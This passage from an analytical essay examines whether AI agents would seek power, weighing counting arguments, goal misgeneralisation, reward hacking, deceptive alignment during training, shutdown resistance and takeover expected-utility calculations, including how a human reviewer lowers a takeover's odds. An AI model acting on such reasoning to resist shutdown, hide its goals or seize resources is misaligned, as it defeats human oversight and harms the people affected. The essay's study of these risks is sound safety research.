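This extends the argument in Thorstad's other paper, where he says he would help an old lady across the street and never rob her, no matter how many other crimes he could commit. He calls permuted goals "motivationally inert", meaning that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

The objection succeeds against the assumption of equal probabilities. Neural networks learn features that many situations share rather than storing a separate reward for every state, so what they learn about garden snakes affects how they respond to albino ones. The figure of n/(n + 1) is therefore not an estimate of how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown.

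However, a network can generalise from the wrong feature, as the agent in CoinRun did. Suppose a warehouse robot receives many shutdown requests during training, but always after it has finished its work. "Stop when asked" and "stop when the work is finished" fit its behaviour equally well. If someone then asks it to stop halfway through a job, it would stop under the first goal and keep working under the second. Which goal it learned depends on which is easier for the network to learn and on whether its training included any requests in the middle of a job, so we can't identify the goal by adding rooms to the warehouse.

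Thorstad accepts that this kind of concern may be real. Current training may give systems little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and more examples might make them safer. He denies only that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem establishes the concern. Their proof does show that good behaviour in training isn't enough to determine how an agent will respond to shutdown if its values for new states are unconstrained. Thorstad replies that learned features constrain those values. How tightly they do so for shutdown is an empirical question.

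Turner now shares much of the doubt about counting arguments. In his 2022 thesis, he estimated a roughly 70% chance that AI with goals unlike ours would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), he criticised counting arguments for the view that training will produce deceptive systems. He has also said that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because he thought of trained agents as maximising reward.

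A reply to the essay objected that the people best known for making counting arguments didn't mean to count functions in the way the essay criticised. That may be so, but whatever they count, they still need a reason to think that training is about equally likely to produce each item.

Turner still thinks we can learn something from the theorems about agents that plan using goals represented inside them, and that the 2022 paper with Tadepalli is more likely to apply to real systems than the 2021 one. If he is right, we would first have to find out whether a trained network plans using such goals. It might instead have learned many rules about how to behave, in which case rearranging the values of distant outcomes would tell us little about it.

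### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Thorstad's old lady is a convincing example partly because most people learn roughly the right values, but trained agents often don't. Sometimes the engineers misspecify the reward, so the agent scores well without doing what they intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

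In other cases, the reward is correct but the goal misgeneralises, as in CoinRun. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where there were many, and in a new environment it cut down the whole forest.

Errors like these don't always lead to self-preservation. Turner's thesis mentions an agent trained on the wrong reward that deliberately died in a video game because scoring points was harder at the start of the next level.

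Thorstad also points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that attached slightly too much importance to people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, but it wouldn't be dangerous. He thinks something much worse has to go wrong for misalignment to lead to the disempowerment of humanity. For example, a system might give disempowerment far less weight than it should, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh disempowerment.

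The second possibility depends on the form of the goal. Suppose a system loses a million points for disempowering humanity and gains one point for each paperclip. A plan that disempowers humanity would still raise its score if it made more than a million extra paperclips. If paperclips can never add more than a thousand points in total, no number of them can make up for the loss. A small error in the penalty therefore matters much less than a failure to limit the gain.

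Thorstad argues that language models are much less likely to take an instruction to extremes, because they understand its limits. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was this system. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests.

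This is good evidence against the idea that a powerful machine can't tell what people mean. But Turner's thesis had already distinguished between knowing what people want and acting on it. Thorstad's question also described the harm openly. In a long task, a system would have to notice the harm in its own plan and give up the plan even though it seemed likely to succeed. One conversation can't show whether a model will do this, so we need tests of what models do when they can act.

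The examples of tomatoes, keys and trees show that training can produce goals nobody intended but, as Thorstad says, they involve simple agents in small environments. They give a reason to expect some wrong goals in more capable systems. We can't tell from them how often those goals will favour resisting shutdown or gathering resources, and they give little support to the catastrophic claim.

### Feedback on steps and feedback on results

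How engineers give feedback also affects whether an agent learns to use convergent means. In the earlier building example, an agent needs a battery to reach any of three rooms. Suppose it at first picks up the battery half the time and then heads for a room at random. The engineers reward it only if it reaches the library, so one run in six succeeds. If the training algorithm makes the agent repeat what it did in successful runs, the agent learns both to pick up the battery and to go to the library.

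If the engineers had rewarded the workshop or the garden instead, the agent would have learned to go there, but it would still have learned to pick up the battery. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility, in which an agent learns the same habit under all three rewards without ever reasoning about what batteries are for.

Now suppose the engineers grade every step by comparing it with a demonstration. The agent learns to pick up the battery only if the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator took one battery, taking a second counts as an error, even if a spare would make success more likely. This training doesn't reward the agent for discovering new ways to succeed.

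Two essays on language models that have learned only to predict text develop a similar idea. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* says that we could describe such a model with a utility function, and even train it by reinforcement learning with a suitable reward, but that thinking of it as an agent pursuing a goal would still be misleading. According to the essay, some systems seem more like agents because they use actions as means to something else. The name of the training method therefore matters less than how much the feedback leaves the system to work out for itself.

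*Implied utilities of simulators are broad dense and shallow* describes a spectrum of utility functions. At one end, the function picks out a tiny target in a huge space of states and actions, and the system has to find its own way there. At the other, the function directly specifies the right output for every input, which leaves little room for instrumental behaviour. The essay warns that a predictor may still develop instrumental behaviour internally, and that even one that hasn't can imitate a power-seeking agent, because such agents appear in the text it predicts.

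Developers commonly train language-model agents first to predict text and later to complete tasks. Rewarding completed tasks gives the model more opportunity to learn convergent means, particularly if it takes many actions before receiving the reward. What it learns depends on what its actions can affect. If an episode ends at the same time whatever the agent does, training can't directly reinforce a habit of postponing the end. If being switched off early can deprive the agent of a chance at reward, and the agent can prevent the shutdown, training may reinforce doing so.

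Habits of this kind can also become goals. The agent that went on collecting keys had learned to value them, though they were originally only a means of opening chests. Turner's thesis describes hypothetical agents that are much more capable and learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because these improved their performance on training tasks. They would then want power for its own sake, and might keep seeking it even after calculating that it was no longer worth the effort.

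*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes a different mechanism that does involve reasoning. A system with a misaligned goal might behave well because it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high reward for behaving well would then reinforce the misaligned goal. Once the system noticed that training was over, it might seek power more openly. Unlike an agent with a habit of picking up batteries, this system would need to recognise its situation and plan beyond the end of training.

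Engineers can also train against a convergent strategy. As Thorstad reports, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents collected coins in small grid-based environments and could press a button to postpone the end of a run. The researchers reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agents learned to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both varying the length and collecting coins.

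This result is striking given the counting arguments, because deliberate training produced behaviour that few randomly drawn rewards would lead to.

Thorstad objects that choosing between run lengths at random makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and nine in a long run. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets nine. An agent that chooses each length half the time gets five on average, and this loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long run increases. Yet both agents get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

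Even where the method works, it removes only the incentive to make a run longer. Within a run of a given length, the agent still has an incentive to collect as many coins as possible. If it could build a tool that doubled its collecting rate and have enough time left to benefit, it would have the same reason to do so as any other agent.

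## How capability changes the result

Capability affects the pursuit claim because it determines whether an agent notices a convergent means and how likely an attempt is to succeed. For example, an agent that would benefit from a better tool builds one only if it can work out that the tool would help and is able to make it.

Yudkowsky judged in his Arbital entry that the abilities that would naturally lead a system to convergent strategies were well beyond those of 2016 machine learning programs. Some of these abilities have since improved much more than others.

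### Four abilities

Instrumental convergence applies only to an agent that chooses actions by their predicted results. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists conditions under which an AI system would rationally try to take over the world, and he points out that being able to plan is not enough. A language model might write an excellent plan when asked, yet produce its other output without predicting its effects. People, too, can plan but often act without planning.

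The agent also needs strategic awareness, which means knowing that it is a system in the world and that people can switch it off, alter it or give it more resources. Many strategies also require the agent to plan over long periods and keep following the plan. Carlsmith compares an agent that doesn't follow through to someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't go. Finally, the agent needs a real chance of success.

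The convergent strategies make different demands on these abilities.

| Strategy | What the agent must know about itself | How much planning it takes | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | That people can switch it off | One step, if it can reach the switch | Operators who notice in time |
| Goal preservation | That training or editing could change its goal | Possibly months of hiding the goal | Tests that reveal the goal |
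| Cognitive enhancement | That it is a program that works better with better code or more computing power | Long research, unless it can simply take more computing power | Limits on access to its code and hardware |
| Better technology | Nothing | Long research | Failed experiments |
| Resources | Nothing, for things such as batteries | From one step to many years | Owners and rivals |
| Keeping choices open | Nothing, unless the irreversible step is its own shutdown | Often one step | Deadlines |

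Fairly simple systems can gather resources or keep choices open, especially if training has given them the habit. Goal preservation usually requires the most capability. The agent has to understand that people might change its goal and that hiding the goal could prevent this, and then it has to keep hiding it.

Better planning makes an agent more likely to do what its goal and environment favour, whether or not that gives it more power. Suppose an agent in the two-door building identifies the better door for its goal with probability c and otherwise takes the wrong one. If it is very patient, 3/4 of goals favour the right door, so it goes right with probability 1/4 + c/2. That is 50% for an agent that guesses and 70% when c is 0.9. If shutdown is replaced with Dreamland, the sealed area with nine flocks of imaginary sheep, and each flock is rewarded independently, only 1/4 of goals favour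 the right door. The same improvement in planning then lowers the chance of going right from 50% to 30%.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

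A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. A model with a forty-hour time horizon may take much less than forty hours to finish a task that would take a person that long, and its goals need not give weight to anything that happens forty hours from now. How far ahead a goal gives weight to outcomes depends instead on deadlines and discount rates.

METR's original data showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If so, Yudkowsky's 2016 judgement is out of date for long tasks whose results a program can check.

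The measurements are less exact than the chart suggests. In January 2026, METR warned that its confidence intervals were still very wide and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the other 26. The trend also depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

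Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gaining power over people who are watching is probably closer to these tasks than to programming, because the agent has no automatic way to check whether its plan is good.

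Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models handled with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail. Because real work is messy, his figures may be the better guide to long plans outside a test, but they also depend on which tasks employees choose to hand over.

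A plan with several hard stages needs much more than 50% reliability at each one. If a plan has five stages and the model succeeds at each half the time, it completes all five about 3% of the time. With 80% reliability at each stage, that rises to about 33%. Retrying failed stages would raise both figures, but a failed attempt to gain power may alert the people who could stop the next one.

People can also catch a plan more easily if the model has to write it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because the model scores close to the top of the scale on the test tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had made a median forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The time horizon without written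 reasoning is therefore growing faster than they expected, but it is still far short of a working week.

Time horizons don't measure strategic awareness. Language models learn much of the knowledge it requires from public text about how companies train, test and switch off AI systems. Some models also help to build their successors. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the company's own models in their development work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). To be useful there, a model has to know a good deal about how training and computing power affect what a system can do. It is harder to establish whether the model applies this knowledge to itself during a task when nobody has raised the subject, because it might answer every question about shutdown correctly and never use the answers when it acts.

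The same investigation gives some idea of how close systems are to improving themselves. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. But staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. A model that tried to improve itself for its own purposes would have to do without much of the human work or redirect it. Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

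### When an attempt pays

Suppose an attempt to gain power succeeds with probability p. Success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and not trying is worth v. The attempt has an expected utility of p, so trying is the better choice if p is greater than v. If v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across goals, the share of goals for which trying is better is also p. If greater capability raises the chance of success from 10% to 90%, that share therefore rises from 10% to 90%, even though the goals haven't changed.

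Two of the five factors in Carlsmith's framework are p and v. The other three are how much the agent would value the world it took over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, and how bad failure would be. Each row after the first in this table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
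| Better status quo: v lies between 0.4 and 1 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| Failure is worth −1 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Making the attempt costs the agent 0.3, whatever the result | 0% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Success is worth only 0.6 | 6% | 30% | 54% | 60% |

All four changes lower the share, but only two still matter when success is certain. A better status quo then makes no difference because success is better than almost anything the agent already has, and a dread of failure makes none because there is no risk of failing. An aversion to making the attempt still deters agents with 30% of goals, however capable they become. A disappointing prize also limits the share, as in Carlsmith's example of someone who would like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

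The table holds v fixed as p rises, which may be unrealistic, because an agent that becomes better at seizing control will often become better at its ordinary work too. Suppose an upgrade raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 but also improves the status quo, so that v lies between 0.5 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. The share of goals for which the attempt is the better choice then falls from 30% to 20%. Whether greater capability makes agents more likely to seek power therefore depends on how much it improves their alternatives.

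A goal can also favour an attempt that the agent never thinks of. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who would profit from robbing an elderly neighbour but has never had the idea. An agent that searches more plans is less likely to miss such a plan, so greater capability can make attempts more common even if p stays the same. Agents also fail to consider some plans because they are obviously bad. Someone fetching coffee for a friend doesn't think of taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up.

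### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that convergence predicts behaviour best when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, because it can choose its favourite outcome. Absolute power also leaves every outcome available, so it ranks above every other situation by inclusion. Inclusion is the simplest of his four orderings, but it can rarely rank real options.

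Tarsney accepts that absolute power is unlikely and may be impossible. But expected utility changes smoothly with the lotteries available, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would be nearly as well off as one with absolute power.

Suppose there are three outcomes, each with a probability of 1/3 if the agent leaves things alone. If the agent tries to gain power and succeeds, it can give any outcome a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. If it fails, it gets its worst outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome would accept a risk of failure of up to 66%, and one that wants only to avoid one outcome would accept up to 33%. In the earlier example, where power let the agent assign only ten percentage points of probability, the limits were 1/6 (about 17%) and 1/21 (about 5%).

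These limits are so high partly because the agent starts with no influence. If it could already raise any one outcome to 60% and leave the others at 20% each, the limits would fall to 39% and 19%. Tarsney makes a similar exception for agents whose prospects are already very desirable, and another for cases where seeking power requires large sacrifices. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about how future agents will behave if, as in the human world today, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power.

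He would like to see calculations of how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. The table above is a crude calculation of this, and it shows the difficulty he mentions, that the answer depends on how we assign probabilities to goals.

Carlsmith reaches a related conclusion about what he calls the classic argument for danger, made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. As he reconstructs it, the argument assumes that some AI systems will be able to take over easily, in many different ways, and with near-certain success. He considers the situation extremely frightening if this assumption is true. If it is even somewhat too strong, the agent faces real trade-offs, and we need to know its goals in much more detail.

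One of his examples, adapted from Bostrom, is a machine whose task is to make at least one paperclip and which takes over the world to keep checking that it has made one. If the machine is already 99.9% sure that it has made its paperclip, v is 0.999. If a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of ending with the machine shut down and the paperclip destroyed, p is at most 0.99 and the attempt isn't worth making. A takeover is worth attempting only if the risk of that outcome is below 0.1%.

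The variety of methods matters because an agent may be averse to some of them. An agent that refuses to lie or kill may still take over if it can find a way that involves neither. Yudkowsky expects this problem to get worse as agents gain options. If engineers add a rule against the agent's preferred plan, its next choice may be the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. For example, an agent with a reason to keep its own off switch might build successors without one.

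Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aversion has a 90% chance of ruling out any given route to power. An agent that knows of one route has a 10% chance of finding it open. If the aversion covers each route independently, an agent that knows of twenty has an 88% chance of finding at least one open. But if an agent objected to the result itself, ruling people against their will, knowing more routes to that result wouldn't help. Carlsmith thinks that when an agent has only a few specific routes, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, even fairly imprecise training against those acts might be enough in some cases.

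### What counts as a cost

In the table, the 0.3 subtracted for making an attempt depends on what the agent wants. This is why Gallow won't assume that this amount is small for a superintelligence whose desires are unknown. If intelligence is compatible with any desires, a superintelligence could strongly dislike seizing control.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a model that makes assumptions about desires explicit. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. The agent chooses which resources to use in each region, which determine what it can do there. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's state doesn't affect its utility.

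Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a course of action that yields new resources without permanently using up others, though it may need some to get started. For example, making solar panels uses energy, but the panels later produce enough to replace it. Suppose an agent's plan gathers nothing in a region the agent is indifferent to, and a cheap lunch is available there that needs only resources the plan leaves idle. They prove that the agent can add the cheap lunch to its plan without losing any utility. The agent gains utility if the new resources make a better plan possible elsewhere.

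Greater capability can turn more plans into "cheap lunches", which return at least as many resources as they use. A system that invents better solar panels can recover its energy sooner, and one that works faster loses less time. Most agents value energy and time only as means, so we can expect these losses to fall without knowing the agent's final goal. We can't infer from greater capability whether the agent is indifferent to a region where people live, because that depends on its goal. Even if the agent cares about the region, the region may not be safe, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, because the agent might prefer it in a different state.

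Gallow gives two further examples of drawbacks, both from having more options. More options take longer to consider, and they may cause resentment in those with fewer. A faster thinker can shorten the deliberation, but its extra ability may make the resentment worse.

### Broad and narrow predictions

Some critics object that a superintelligent system would be inherently unpredictable, so nobody can say that it would gather resources or protect itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply with the example of playing against a very strong chess program. You can't predict its next move unless you play as well as it does, but you can be very confident that it will win. Predicting that a system will gather resources is like predicting that the program will win, because many different plans would fit the prediction.

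Greater ability makes a broad prediction, such as that an agent will gather more energy, more reliable, but it makes a narrow prediction about which method the agent will use less reliable. Suppose each method of gathering energy has an independent 30% chance of beating the best plan that gathers none. An agent that knows only one method uses it with a probability of 30%. An agent that knows ten, each equally likely to be the best, gathers energy by some method with a probability of about 97%, but uses any particular method with a probability of only about 10%.

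Arbital gives mining with pickaxes as an example of a narrow strategy. A better alternative to pickaxes is much more likely to exist than a better alternative to every way of acquiring resources. Yudkowsky notes an exception for problems with a clear best answer. If people can solve a chess problem, two very strong engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve it in the same way. A narrow prediction can also be safe when physics allows few good alternatives. Yudkowsky imagines travellers who find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine is for, they could reasonably guess that somebody built it for a purpose, because an efficient way to carry energy is useful for so many purposes.

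The calculation about energy includes extra methods only for gathering it. A more capable agent may also find better ways to manage with what it has, and then even the broad prediction that it will gather resources could fail. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely for matter and energy. He supposes that an unopposed superintelligence could make 10^55 paperclips by converting all the matter it could reach. Since a capable agent should do at least as well as any plan people can describe, we should expect at least that many paperclips, whatever method it uses. To predict that it would gather nothing, we would need a plan that makes more paperclips without gathering.

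This argument is convincing for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but it depends on the goal being open-ended and on nothing opposing the agent. For an agent that wants one paperclip, a plan that uses almost no resources may already be almost as good as any other. If so, greater capability would give us more reason to predict that the agent will get its paperclip, but not much more reason to predict that it will gather resources.

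### Capable at what?

A superhuman chess engine beats every human player but makes no attempt to stop anyone from switching it off. It represents only the board and pieces and chooses only among legal moves, so none of the continuations it examines includes being switched off. It will defend its king and win material whenever this helps it to checkmate, but it has no chance of gaining power outside the game, and making it stronger at chess wouldn't change that.

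Omohundro's chess robot has the same goal as an ordinary chess engine, but it resists shutdown because it knows about the world outside the game and can act there. The difference comes from the agent's strategic awareness and the actions available to it. A mediocre general-purpose agent that knows it runs on computers and is allowed to rent more of them is better placed to gather computing power than the world's best chess engine.

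The same caution applies to METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks and so are most informative about plans that consist largely of programming. A model that can complete a week's programming might still fail at an hour's work that involves negotiating with a supplier or handling physical equipment.

An agent's chance of success also depends on the people and safeguards around it. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of getting control of a company's servers. The company then requires a human reviewer to approve any change in access, and the system would fool the reviewer one time in ten. The system is as capable as before, but p falls from 0.6 to 0.06. If v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour the attempt falls from 60% to 6%.

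## When other agents are present

An agent can have a lot of option power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, without taking any from others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the others would defer. Each of them could therefore get any pizza for certain, so they all have absolute power in Tarsney's sense at the same time.

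This works only because no two of them use their power for different things. If one insisted on anchovies and another on none, at most one could succeed. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because an agent can get the outcome it wants only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power in those circumstances also seeks, to some extent, to take it from others. He leaves the exact conditions to future work.

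A further condition is that the agents' choices affect each other. Friends who each order their own pizza can disagree about toppings without getting in each other's way. If the kitchen has only enough cheese for one pizza, they become rivals again, even if none of them cares what the others eat. Deference also matters, because an agent that always stopped when asked could have enormous option power over its task while its overseers kept the power to stop it.

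Sharing a goal removes one reason for agents to take power from each other, but power can still become concentrated. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can happen when a team of agents is trained only on its task. If a single agent then fails or turns hostile, the whole team may lose most of its reward. They argue for explicitly limiting the concentration of power during training.

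### A region that can't fight back

Scarce resources can bring an agent into conflict with people it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares work out when this happens, using their model of a universe divided into regions. The agent's action in a region and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back.

Their first theorem showed only that an agent loses nothing by taking a "cheap lunch", which pays back the resources it uses, from a region it is indifferent to. A second theorem gives conditions under which every optimal plan takes something from such a region. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get elsewhere without drawing on the region. The theorem applies if:

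- some plan for the other regions gives the agent more than u;
- a cheap lunch in the region it is indifferent to supplies the extra resources for that plan in time;
- the cheap lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves idle.

A third theorem covers agents that do care about the region. They will still take from it if the plan's advantage over u is greater than the largest difference the region's own state could make to their utility.

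Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may care about some regions more than others.

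Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two regions, a workshop and a meadow. The workshop starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. People live in the meadow, which starts as 1010, and they like it that way. The agent starts with no energy. Using only the workshop, it can burn two bits and turn the other two into 1s, so u is 2. If it burns all four bits in the meadow instead, it can turn the whole workshop into 1s, so u is 4. An agent that is indifferent to the meadow will therefore burn all of the meadow's bits.

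Now suppose the agent also values each 1 in the meadow at w.

| Value of w | Workshop at the end | Meadow at the end | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Four 1s | XXXX | 4 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Three 1s and an X | 1X1X | 3 + 2w |
| Above 1 | One 1 and three Xs | 1111 | 1 + 4w |

No value of w makes the agent preserve the meadow as its inhabitants like it. If the agent leaves the meadow alone, it scores 2 + 2w, but it can always score one more by burning the two 0s there. The third theorem guarantees some interference when w is below 1/2, because the gain of 2 is then greater than 4w, the most the meadow could be worth. At higher values of w the agent still interferes, and when w is above 1 it uses energy from the workshop to remake the meadow. Caring about the place where people live is therefore not enough unless the agent cares about the same features of it as they do.

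However, the people in the meadow do nothing to stop the agent. In this model, a region's next state depends only on its present state and what the agent does there, so the inhabitants can't attack the workshop in return. We could add a rule that lets them sell energy at a fixed price, but they couldn't bargain over the price or make their cooperation depend on how the agent behaves elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if we assume the agent can somehow predict the results of its actions in regions where others live.

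This limits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply to people who think that powerful machines would leave us alone because resources are so abundant. They answer that pointing to more energy elsewhere isn't enough, because we would also have to show that a machine would lose more than it gained by stripping Earth as well. They think this is implausible because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly 100 million more. The answer is convincing for an agent that nobody can harm and that can always use more energy. If people could destroy the agent's equipment in space, it would have to weigh that loss against the energy it gained from Earth.

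### Two agents in a maze

In a write-up of a project that Turner mentored, Jacob Stavrianos describes the intuition that most agents will fight over resources once they are sufficiently advanced, but says it wasn't clear how to formalise this intuition. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) extend Turner and colleagues' POWER measure to two agents and compute it on small grids.

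Harris and Suo model a person as Agent H and an AI system as Agent A. They first train H to pursue many randomly drawn goals while A moves at random. They then freeze what H has learned and train A to do as well as possible against H. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they have no time to adapt.

For every pair of positions, Harris and Suo calculate each agent's POWER, the average value of being in that situation across the goals the agent might have. They then calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWERs. A correlation of 1 means the agents' POWERs rise and fall together exactly, and a negative correlation means positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

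In the main experiments, the two agents' goals are statistically independent, so knowing one agent's goal gives no information about the other's. The maze has 31 cells. In one version the agents can share a cell, which gives 961 pairs of positions. In the other they can't, so either agent can block a corridor.

| Agents' patience | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
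| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although neither agent's goal is to oppose the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Preventing the agents from sharing a cell reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both have less POWER when they are next to each other and so both benefit from staying apart. The same rule increases the conflict between far-sighted agents. A has the most POWER when H is in a dead-end corridor and A is close enough to block the exit, while H has much less POWER there. This advantage appeared quite suddenly at some γ above 0.9.

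When the two agents always had the same goal, their POWERs were identical. On a smaller grid of nine cells, the agents' POWERs had a correlation of about −0.5 when their goals were independent. That correlation rose to zero when the goals had a correlation of about 0.2, although this figure depends on how the experimenters mixed shared and independent goals.

The agents conflict even when they can walk through each other. Harris and Suo explain that each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, with an independent value for every pair of positions, so whenever A moves, H faces a completely new set of rewards.

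Suppose H can move to either of two cells, and each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If A can't move, H takes the better cell and gets 2/3 on average. If A is equally likely to end up in either of two cells, each of H's moves is worth the average of two rewards, and the better move gives H only about 0.62 on average. A's freedom to move makes H worse off even if A has no interest in H. H's freedom affects A much less, because A has learned to predict exactly what H will do.

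If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could share cells, this conflict would disappear. H's POWER would depend only on where H was and A's only on where A was, so the correlation across all 961 pairs would be exactly zero. The two figures for agents that can share a cell therefore depend on the assumption that each agent's goals also involve the other's position. People sometimes care where a machine is, but they rarely assign an unrelated value to each place it might be.

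The blocked corridor is better evidence of a conflict over power, because H would lose options there whatever its goals were about. But A's gain from trapping H probably also depends heavily on the assumption about rewards. An agent that only wanted to reach certain cells would gain nothing from trapping H unless H might get in its way.

Harris describes the results of the series as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The results support the usefulness claim in these settings by showing that restricting the other agent can be valuable for many goals. The correlations don't measure how often A would actually trap H. Harris and Suo say their conclusions come from examples and fall far short of a systematic study.

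### Trade or seizure

People can adapt and fight back, which gives an agent a reason to deal with them peacefully. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers who think this would make powerful AI systems behave ethically. Hall suggested in 2007 that such systems would do so to benefit from trade and comparative advantage. Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems must become ethical.

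Comparative advantage means that an agent can gain from trade even with someone who is worse at everything. Suppose a machine can make ten solar panels or write ten reports in an hour, while a person can make one panel or write five reports. To write a report, the machine gives up a panel it could have made, while the person gives up only a fifth of a panel. If the machine trades half a panel for each report, both gain.

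Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than leaving each other alone, but Yudkowsky's Arbital entry argues that this comparison leaves out the most important alternative, seizure. Trading with people and respecting their property may produce more paperclips than doing nothing. But respecting property isn't a convergent strategy if an agent could make far more by ignoring property rights and using people's atoms to build better machinery. In the example, the machine gains the equivalent of two and a half panels an hour by buying the person's five reports. It would gain ten panels an hour if the energy that supports the person could run a second machine instead.

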